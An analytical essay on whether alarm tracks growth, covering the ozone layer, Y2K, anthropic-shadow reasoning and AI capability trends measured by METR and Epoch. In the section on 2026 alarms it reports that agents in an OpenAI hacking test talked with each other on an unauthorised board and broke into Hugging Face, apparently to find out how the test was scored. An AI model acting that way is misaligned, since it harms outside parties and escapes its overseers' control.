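The ozone hole opened during a plateau in the production of CFCs, the gases that caused it. World production of the two main CFCs peaked in 1974, fell for several years as Americans gave up spray cans, and was not much higher in 1985 than in 1974. But the gases last so long that their concentration in the air kept rising. The damage depended on that concentration rather than on yearly production, so flat production was no reason for comfort.

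Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later tightened the limits. They have now phased out 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the World Meteorological Organization, quoted in Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026). NASA scientist Richard Stolarski told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work as well as it did.

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world without the treaty, in which production of these chemicals grew by 3 per cent a year. Two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065, according to Live Science's *Climate Success Story*. Newman and colleagues found that ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics would have held steady until about 2053 and then collapsed to almost nothing within five years. By 2060, the ultraviolet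 radiation that burns skin would have more than doubled in summer across the northern middle latitudes.

The simulation itself extrapolates exponential growth. At 3 per cent a year, production in 2065 would be ten times as high as in 1987. A sceptic could reasonably reply that demand for refrigerators and spray cans would have levelled off before then. That would have delayed the damage but probably not prevented it, because the hole had already opened at the production levels of the 1970s and early 1980s.

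Measurements since the treaty support the chemistry behind the simulation. Levels of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have dropped by about a third since 2000, relative to their levels before the hole appeared, according to IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025). The hole's ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons in 2025, compared with an average of 50.1 million tons between 1990 and 2010 (WMO, 2026).

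The hole was much larger in 2026, when unusually strong winds around Antarctica made it the seventh largest in 48 years. But The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes Paul Newman's estimate that it could have been one to two million square miles larger, or roughly 10 to 20 per cent, with the chemical levels of 2000. Weather can easily hide an improvement of that size in a single year, so the steady decline in the chemicals is better evidence of recovery than the size of the hole in any one year. Researchers expect the hole to close by the 2070s.

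Most people who worried about the ozone layer feared cancer and failed harvests rather than extinction, so their fear was not quite existential. But the case shows that counting disasters that never came as false alarms can be misleading. In Palladium, Landau-Taylor includes CFCs, smog and acid rain among the problems that industry proved able to solve, and notes that most wealthy countries made the remedies for industrial pollution compulsory. The solutions show that some people were too pessimistic about what industry could do, but not that the pollution was harmless, and governments might not have required the remedies if nobody had been alarmed.

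### The Year 2000 problem

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is a harder case. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so computers might mistake 2000 for 1900. By the late 1990s many people expected widespread failures, and the most pessimistic predicted the collapse of civilisation. A significant minority stored water and canned food in case of disaster.

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, estimated that the country had spent $100 billion on preparations. The committee knew of hundreds of faults after the date change, including late payments by Medicare, the public health insurer for older people, trouble with emergency telephone lines in several places, and a degraded spy satellite. None caused serious disruption. The committee concluded that the danger had been real and the spending necessary.

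John Quiggin, an Australian economist and one of the few people who had expressed doubts in the press before 2000, disagreed. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) argued that most of the money had been wasted. Its best evidence comes from countries and businesses that did little to prepare. Italy's coordinating body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany around the new year, but neither those countries nor the many unprepared small businesses elsewhere suffered serious failures.

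Quiggin also argued that people could have known this in advance. Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of the failures would occur in 1999, because many computers would already be handling dates in 2000, and the rest in 2000. By that estimate, there would be about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. Nobody had reported a critical system failing in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

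A count of zero is less conclusive than this suggests. If the expected number of critical failures in 1999 had been three, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none, and the expected number for 2000 would have been five or six. But five or six failures would not have ended civilisation, so the argument still works well against the apocalyptic version of the fear.

The Senate committee had several explanations for why less-prepared countries had so little trouble. It said these countries made many repairs in the last two months of 1999, using methods that others had already worked out. Multinational companies fixed their own foreign offices and pushed their host countries to prepare. Many operators also switched to manual control or had extra staff ready. Quiggin replied that borrowed methods could not have helped much if, as the standard account held, engineers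 had to check vast numbers of individual devices. He also thought Italy had too many computers for backwardness to explain its lack of trouble.

Some failures went unreported. The committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the international coordination centre, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. In Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, the committee's chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, said many people abroad had been too embarrassed to discuss their problems. Embarrassment could explain missing reports of payroll errors, but nobody could have hidden the collapse of a national power grid.

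One of the committee's findings also supports Quiggin. People had worried most about embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, aircraft and industrial equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 per cent of these chips to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 lowered the estimate to 0.001 per cent. The most frightening prediction was therefore wrong, and engineers discovered this by testing before the date arrived.

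The repairs may still have been useful. When Quiggin returned to the subject in *Y2K*, a blog post 25 years after the date change, several programmers objected in the comments. One, who had worked on software for medical laboratories, said his team had found faults that would have affected a company testing samples from millions of patients in Queensland. Quiggin accepted that repairs mattered for organisations like these, but said his complaint was about everyone else, including the offices that had to check their microwave ovens.

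The evidence suggests that the Y2K repairs probably prevented some serious local failures, but that there was never much danger to civilisation. Whether the spending was sensible depends on what people knew at the time. Spending $100 billion to prevent a loss of $10 trillion, about one year's American output, is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above 1 per cent. It was reasonable to believe the chance was that high in 1998, but much less so by late 1999.

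Hardly anyone tried to settle the question afterwards. Australia's report on its estimated A$12 billion of Y2K spending was 17 pages long, and *A precautionary tale* (2002) found that the most common defence of the money was that it was worth it "just to be on the safe side". Quiggin blames the incentives. An official who ordered repairs could claim success if nothing happened, while one who advised waiting would save some money at best and take the blame for any failure. Successful prevention and a false alarm both end with nothing happening, so telling them apart requires a comparison with people who did not prepare. Y2K offered many such comparisons, but there is only one atmosphere, so scientists studying the ozone layer have to rely on chemistry and simulations.

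### How much a clean record proves

The evidential claim often takes the form of a list. People expected disaster from bombers, overpopulation, computers and nanotechnology, and they were wrong each time. The difficulty is that a list of this length would not be surprising even if the dangers had been considerable. Ten independent dangers that each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster would all pass safely with a probability of:

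0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

If each of ten dangers had a 26 per cent chance of causing disaster, all ten would still pass safely about 5 per cent of the time. To be equally confident that such dangers carry a risk below 1 per cent each, we would need about 300 to pass without a disaster. The real list is much shorter, and its entries are not independent. Three of the fears Landau-Taylor describes (explosions, radioactivity and nuclear winter) concern the same nuclear war. Not all the dangers have passed either, since that war could still happen.

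Extinction raises a further problem, because nobody would be left to record it. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that observers can only find that their own species has survived so far, however dangerous its history was.

Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, uses a simple model to show how this could distort estimates of risk. Let P be the chance that some natural catastrophe, such as a huge volcanic eruption, happened in our past, and Q the chance that our species would survive it. Given that we exist, the probability that the catastrophe happened is:

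PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

If 100 planets like ours each had a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe (P), and observers had a 10 per cent chance of surviving it (Q), the catastrophe would strike 50 planets and observers would survive on five of them. Adding the 50 planets that escaped, 55 would still have observers, but only five of those, or 9 per cent, would have the catastrophe in their past. If those observers estimated the risk from their own histories, their average estimate would be less than a fifth of the true figure. In 2010 Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the "anthropic shadow".

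The anthropic shadow nearly disappears for smaller catastrophes. If Q is 99 per cent instead of 10, the share of surviving planets with the catastrophe in their past is 49.7 per cent, close to the true 50. People would have noticed if hundreds of millions had starved in the 1970s, or if bombing had destroyed the cities of Europe and left survivors in the countryside. Nobody can use the anthropic shadow to excuse the predictions of these disasters, and their failure is evidence against the reasoning behind them.

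A technology that could plausibly kill everyone will often kill thousands or millions first, so a long period without such accidents is also reassuring. This evidence is weaker for self-replicating technologies, because a single escape might go from harmless to catastrophic without causing a smaller disaster first.

Philosophers disagree about whether the anthropic shadow biases our risk estimates even for extinction. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that it does not. An example from the philosopher John Leslie shows why someone might doubt the bias. A prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen could not have observed his own death, but he can still reasonably suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, our survival could be evidence that the dangers were small.

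The two views give different answers in a simple case. Suppose ten dangers to the species carried either a 10 per cent risk each or a 1 per cent risk each, and both possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand. A species would survive all ten 35 per cent of the time in the first case and 90 per cent in the second. If our survival counts as ordinary evidence, the probability that the risks were small rises from 50 to 72 per cent. If it counts for nothing, because we could not have observed anything else, the probability stays at 50 per cent. Even if survival does count, there is still a 28 per cent chance that each danger carried a 10 per cent risk, so survival gives only modest support to the claim that the risks were small.

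Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem for some natural dangers. If events that sterilise planets were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early in cosmic history. Earth formed fairly late, and from this they calculated with 99.9 per cent confidence that such events strike a planet less than once in a billion years. The result is also reassuring about particle accelerators, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature, but it doesn't apply to technologies whose effects don't already occur in nature.

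### What failed alarms justify

If people often raise alarms when there is no danger, a new alarm is weak evidence by itself. Suppose a danger is real in 5 per cent of cases, and a popular alarm arises in 90 per cent of the real cases and half of the others. An alarm should then raise the probability of danger only from 5 to about 9 per cent. A long run of false alarms is a good reason to think that alarms are common even when there is no danger.

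Landau-Taylor thinks the usual mistake is to conclude, without justification, that an apocalypse will happen soon because it is possible. Much of the reasoning in the earlier cases fits this description. Drexler's arithmetic about assemblers, for example, was correct, but it gave no reason to expect anyone to build one. Landau-Taylor's advice to demand a complete argument is therefore sensible, and the two most useful things to ask for are a mechanism and a date.

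People can test the mechanism behind a feared disaster without waiting for it to happen. Engineers tested embedded chips and found that nearly all would work. Landau-Taylor cites a similar test of nuclear winter, which depends on smoke rising into the stratosphere and staying there. Smoke from the oil wells that burned in the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as predicted, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 reached the stratosphere but cleared faster than the models implied. These results weaken the theory but don't refute it, because a burning city differs from both an oil well and a forest, and the 2017 smoke rose partly because sunlight heated it, which is one of the steps the theory requires.

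A prediction with a date can be proved wrong, as Ehrlich's was. But a danger can be real even if no one can give an exact date for it, just as someone can understand how a dam might break without knowing the year. To assess such a danger, it is usually enough to ask what would have to happen first and how we would notice it.

The evidential claim therefore holds only in a narrower form. If a fear is based only on a rising curve, and nobody can explain how the technology would do harm or roughly what level it would have to reach, the history of failed alarms justifies giving that fear little weight. If independent evidence also shows that growth will stop below any plausible danger level, hardly any reason for fear remains. This reasoning would not have justified ignoring the warning about CFCs in 1984. The warning was ten years old by then and nobody had yet reported an ozone hole, but Molina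 and Rowland had described a mechanism that other scientists could check.

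## Artificial intelligence as the open case

By most measures, AI's growth phase has not ended, so nobody can yet compare the fear of AI with what follows that phase. Some researchers point to charts of this growth and expect AI systems to become more capable than people, pursue goals that nobody intended and resist attempts to stop them. Others cite the same charts but expect these systems to cure diseases and make everyone rich.

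### Two measures of progress

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit group in Berkeley, California, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times software engineers on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to the AI. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the human working time of tasks that it completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain that METR used 228 tasks and fitted a curve of this form for each system:

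log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. A more capable system has a higher α, and β measures how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds, that GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled seven and a half times in 35 months, or about once every five months.

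METR then began to run out of difficult tasks. Its confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon was 5 to 66 hours, because the system solved some of the hardest tasks. In January METR (2026) had more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, but in a February progress report METR (2026) called even the larger set nearly saturated. In May it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

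METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026, adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand but fit the earlier trend.

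The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. Like METR, Epoch infers a system's ability from the tests it passes, but it doesn't tie the score to human time. It can therefore include more kinds of test, though a point on the index has no everyday meaning. Epoch gave GPT-4 about 126 points, GPT-5 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now lead the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

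Epoch estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In past data, about five points corresponded to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80 per cent success, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling roughly every four months. The same progress therefore appears as a straight line on the ECI and an exponential on METR's chart. Neither measure shows the yearly gain shrinking, so AI is still in its growth phase on both.

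However, some of the early growth was easier to achieve than it looked. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AI and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks hardly differed. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens the evidence for rapid progress in 2023 and 2024 more than the evidence for progress since.

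### The Wharton curve

In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, two of them at its Wharton School, disputed that METR's data showed exponential growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took the 15 systems that had led METR's chart between 2019 and November 2025 and fitted a sigmoid:

h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂), where σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

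In this formula h is the time horizon, d the release date and γ the ceiling. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months in the past. At that time METR's figures for the leading systems ranged from about 1.5 hours (OpenAI's o3) to 2.3 hours (GPT-5). A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the implied ceiling was between three and five hours.

Astral Codex Ten ranks this forecast first among premature predictions of a plateau, because the next model released, Opus 4.6, was already well above the curve. It came out in the same month as the paper. METR had meanwhile changed its task set, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon to about 3.5 hours, but raising the paper's ceiling in proportion would still leave it well below the 12 hours estimated for Opus 4.6. The wide interval around that estimate left some doubt until Mythos reached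 at least 16 hours in May.

The sigmoid's fit looked impressive, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340 for METR's exponential, because Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes. This made the longest horizons dominate the score. A 10 per cent error on a horizon of 160 minutes adds 16² = 256 to the total before averaging, while a 100 per cent error on GPT-4's 4-minute horizon adds only 4² = 16. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, which give equal weight to equal percentage errors. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the two fits were not directly comparable and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They said they aimed to show how fragile the forecasts were.

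Their second model is more interesting. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for a system's basic ability and one for "reasoning", the practice of training systems to work through a problem at length before answering. Basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 on this model, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. To show what such a model implies, they analysed a product of k sigmoids with inflection points spaced α apart. The percentage growth rate of that product is:

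Σ(1 − σ(x − iα)), summed over i = 1 to k

Each term starts near 1 and falls towards 0 as its component matures, so the total can only decline. But METR's doubling time, which was about seven months over 2019 to 2025, shortened to about four. Such an acceleration requires a new component, such as reasoning, which arrived in September 2024. Ge and colleagues similarly concluded that exponential growth will end if breakthroughs stop. The failure of their first curve suggests that the reasoning wave was larger than they thought, or that another had already begun, but it doesn't refute their conclusion.

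### Benchmarks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that every task can be scored automatically, that none involves working with other people, and that few have a penalty for mistakes. He also criticises METR for taking its human times from a small, unrepresentative group. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR typically had about four human attempts per task, and used an expert's estimate for the 29 per cent of tasks without valid timings.

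In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared the benchmark with records of what AI agents do inside AI companies. He calculated that agents could handle research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80 per cent success, after adjusting in the agents' favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from the ECI and METR's chart overstated these lengths by factors of 41 and 33. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of rapid automation, overstated them more than a hundredfold.

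Naam concedes that exponential growth would soon close a hundredfold gap, which is only about seven doublings. His stronger claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 per cent figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's own summary gives a very different impression. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the success rates in the top two rows of the table below. The bottom two rows are rough estimates calculated from those rates, using METR's type of curve.

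| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied task length at 50% success | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Implied task length at 80% success | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the task length at 50 per cent success doubled in about five months, roughly in line with METR's chart, while the length at 80 per cent hardly changed. Both sides could therefore be right. The 80 per cent row is less certain because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the data, but it is close to Naam's figure.

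Task length is probably not the main reason agents fail at real work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of requests to monitor a training run but only 25 per cent of requests to write software for running finished models. An agent that almost always fails at some kinds of work can get much better at the rest without reaching 80 per cent success overall. OpenAI also warned that its staff may have delegated different tasks as the agents improved.

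When METR's May result caused alarm on social media, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar for reliability. METR put Mythos's time horizon at 16 hours or more for 50 per cent success and about 4 hours for 80 per cent. If the 50 per cent horizon was 16 hours, the odds of success on the fitted curve equal 16 hours divided by the length of the task. Mythos would then succeed 95 per cent of the time, or at odds of 19 to 1, on tasks of about 50 minutes, and 99 per cent of the time on tasks of about 10 minutes.

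If the whole curve moved to longer tasks at METR's pace, the length of task that AI completes 99 per cent of the time would reach 16 hours a little over two years after the length it completes 50 per cent of the time did. OpenAI's data give some reason to doubt that this would happen in real work. A benchmark of everyday office and household tasks also supports Marcus. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

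METR's November update found a similar divide. Progress remained exponential on tasks with checkable answers, but when METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At Epoch, Hong tested six models on real work from its office. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

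The political writer Richard Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but says this makes the lack of disruption more puzzling. He asks where the economic growth and job losses are. In a later article, he says people who regard AI as a normal technology prefer to look at markets, while those who expect utopia or doom listen to the industry.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. An industry can grow this fast for some time without changing national statistics much. If it makes up 0.1 per cent of an economy, growing eightfold adds only 0.7 per cent to that economy. But at this pace the industry would soon be large enough to affect those statistics noticeably, so Hanania's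 question should have a clear answer within a few years.

His question is also more relevant to hype than to danger. An unreliable agent makes a poor employee because someone has to check everything it does, but it can still be useful to an attacker, who can try again after a failure. If each attempt to break into a computer has a 10 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 88 per cent. AI is also improving fastest at tasks with checkable results, and breaking into a computer is one of them.

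### AI in AI research

The main reply to the sceptics is that AI may speed up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. It reported on 5 November that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause.

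Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains why this frightened people. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), each model helps build the next, which arrives sooner and helps more. A fixed twofold speedup would only make the line steeper, so 14 points on the index would take six months instead of a year. Recursive self-improvement would keep shortening the interval. If the first 14 points took a year and each further 14 points took half as long as the previous 14, all the later gains would fit into one more year.

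METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi takes the redactions as a sign that the full case is stronger than the published one. That may be so, but readers who don't already trust METR's judgment can't be persuaded by evidence they haven't seen.

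The published evidence has alternative explanations. METR itself noted that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Naam thinks much of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of it to higher spending. OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, yet the company's internal index has been rising only about a sixth faster than Epoch's estimate for the industry. If heavy use of agents were enough to double the pace, the difference would probably be larger.

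Other estimates of the effect also vary widely. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that AI had more than doubled each researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, compared with a 1.3-fold increase a year earlier. METR's staff, who knew that people tend to overestimate this effect, gave the lowest answers.

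METR also had six AI systems compete in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best systems improved the record by only about 1 and 1.5 per cent, with a budget of up to $10,000 a run. Newer systems might do better, but the result shows how much harder it is to improve something experts have already optimised.

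The acceleration at Anthropic is probably real, and AI is probably one of its causes. Whether it will become self-reinforcing depends on judgment, such as choosing what to research next. METR and OpenAI both still find AI weakest at judgment. OpenAI's staff credited people with most of the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra.

### Cegłowski on AI

In his 2014 talk at Idle Words, Cegłowski said that anyone doing serious work in AI would call its progress "slow and linear", as in other sciences. As evidence, he described the best brain simulation then available, which modeled a worm with 302 neurons. The simulated worm could wiggle, but it did not fully reproduce a real worm's movement.

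His description was doubtful even then. In the main contest for recognising objects in photographs, the best program's error rate had fallen from about 26 per cent in 2011 to 7 per cent in 2014. Progress after that was much faster than he expected. By Naam's account, the length of task that AI could complete with 80 per cent success rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026, a gain of several thousandfold. The worm was a poor guide because developers built these systems without simulating any brain. Progress on the ECI is linear, but only because of how Epoch scales the index.

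Cegłowski also thought it significant that the people most afraid of AI had the least experience with it. That is no longer true. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Cegłowski underestimated AI's growth, but Elon Musk, whom he quoted, predicted danger too early. In 2014, Musk expected a risk of "something seriously dangerous" from AI within five years, or ten at most. The ten years ended in 2024 without a catastrophe.

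### Hope and fear since 2022

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The table's last column gives rough METR horizons for the best systems at the time.

| Survey | More concerned | More excited | Best time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 30 seconds |
| August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 4 minutes |
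| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 10–20 minutes |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 1.5–2 hours |

Concern rose by 14 points in the eight months after ChatGPT's release and then stayed level for two years, while the time horizon grew more than twentyfold. If concern followed either the time horizon or its yearly gain, it should have kept climbing. Excitement fell while AI was improving quickly, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that hope and fear rise together. Concern most likely jumped because millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time and read about it in the news.

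Pew's question covers jobs, privacy and much else. YouGov asked specifically whether people were concerned that AI would end the human race, and found 46 per cent of Americans at least somewhat concerned in April 2023 and 43 per cent in June 2025. This fear also stayed roughly steady during rapid growth, and the familiarity that came with much wider use of AI hadn't reduced it much.

In surveys of AI researchers, too, expected growth changed while fear did not. The research group AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading conferences when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. Yet in both years the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. If the researchers had extrapolated fear from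 growth, that estimate should have risen when the expected date became 13 years earlier.

Investors seem to follow the curves much more closely. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street analysts studying METR's chart for signs that the boom is slowing or speeding up, and mentions a half-serious claim that the chart is holding up the global stock market. But investors' hopes have also wavered at odd times. The Economist ran its column about AI losing its hype in August 2024, a month before the first reasoning model began the steepest part of METR's curve.

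### The alarm of 2026

Alarm about AI rose on at least three occasions in 2026, each with a different trigger. The first followed METR's result for Mythos in May. People were responding directly to a growth curve, and many assumed that the doublings would continue. Marcus calls this assumption the "trillion pound baby fallacy", after someone who sees a baby double in weight in its first months and expects it to keep doubling until college. The episode is good evidence for the second premise, that people form large hopes and fears by extrapolating growth, at least among those who follow such charts.

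The second rise came after AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

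Nguyen and Fithian write that slowing AI development became front-page news in the United States that summer. They add that METR's chart had already helped build support for a slowdown, including from Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. So some prominent people were convinced before the subject reached the front pages, around the time of the breach. The growth rate can't explain that timing, since the ECI was rising at nearly the same pace as in 2025. But the level of capability matters, because agents with GPT-4's abilities could hardly have carried out such an attack.

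Like Three Mile Island, the breach was an accident that changed the discussion more than any trend had. But news coverage measures only attention, so the best test of belief would be to compare answers to YouGov's question about extinction from just before and just after July.

The third occasion was METR's report on Anthropic in November, which was news because of the growth rate itself. Rodriguez says the report changed the minds of some experts who had thought self-improvement was further off. Newsroom America mentions both the resulting fears and Anthropic's very successful public share sale. Hope and fear were therefore both high among people close to the industry, as the descriptive claim predicts for a growth phase.

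### If progress slows

A slowdown in AI would test the claim that slower growth makes fear fade better than any earlier case, because AI's doubling time is so short. By Price's rule of thumb, a quantity that doubles every four months should pass from free growth to saturation in about a year. If the claim is right, fear of AI should drop within a year or two of a clear slowdown, such as a fall in the ECI's yearly gain from 14 points to below 7. If Landau-Taylor is right that people tire of an apocalypse after twenty or thirty years, a fear that became popular in 2023 should last into the 2040s whether or not growth slows. If incidents matter most, fear should rise again after the next breach, even if capabilities have plateaued.

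Hope could collapse sooner, because investors have paid for a particular rate of growth. If the doubling time METR measures for task length went from four months back to seven, AI would still be improving exponentially, but task length would grow a little over threefold a year instead of eightfold. Earlier AI winters also began when results fell short of promises, while computers kept improving.

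Marcus and Naam would probably say a slowdown confirmed that benchmarks had exaggerated AI's abilities. Marcus expects growth to run into limits such as shortages of energy and chips, or problems whose answers no program can check. In his view, the systems are still far from general intelligence, so a plateau would leave them well short of posing an existential danger.

People who fear AI would reply that the slowdown has to be very sharp to help. Suppose that the danger level is 28 points above today's best score, which is two years away at the present rate. If the yearly gain shrank by a fifth every year, the total still to come would be:

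14 + 11.2 + 9.0 + … = 14/0.2 = 70 points

AI would reach the danger level about four months late. The total would stop at 28 points, just about at the danger level, only if the gain halved every year. Nobody knows where that level is, and human extinction may not correspond to any single number on such an index. But AI had reached the danger level for breaking into a company's computers by July 2026, and a plateau now would leave that ability in place. A plateau would also give other developers time to match that ability, and falling prices would make it available to more people.

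Progress could also slow because people chose to slow it, as Amodei proposed. Fear would then have helped cause the slowdown, much as fear of fallout helped end the testing of giant bombs. If people became calmer afterwards, pollsters would need to ask whether they thought AI had become safer or had merely stopped improving.
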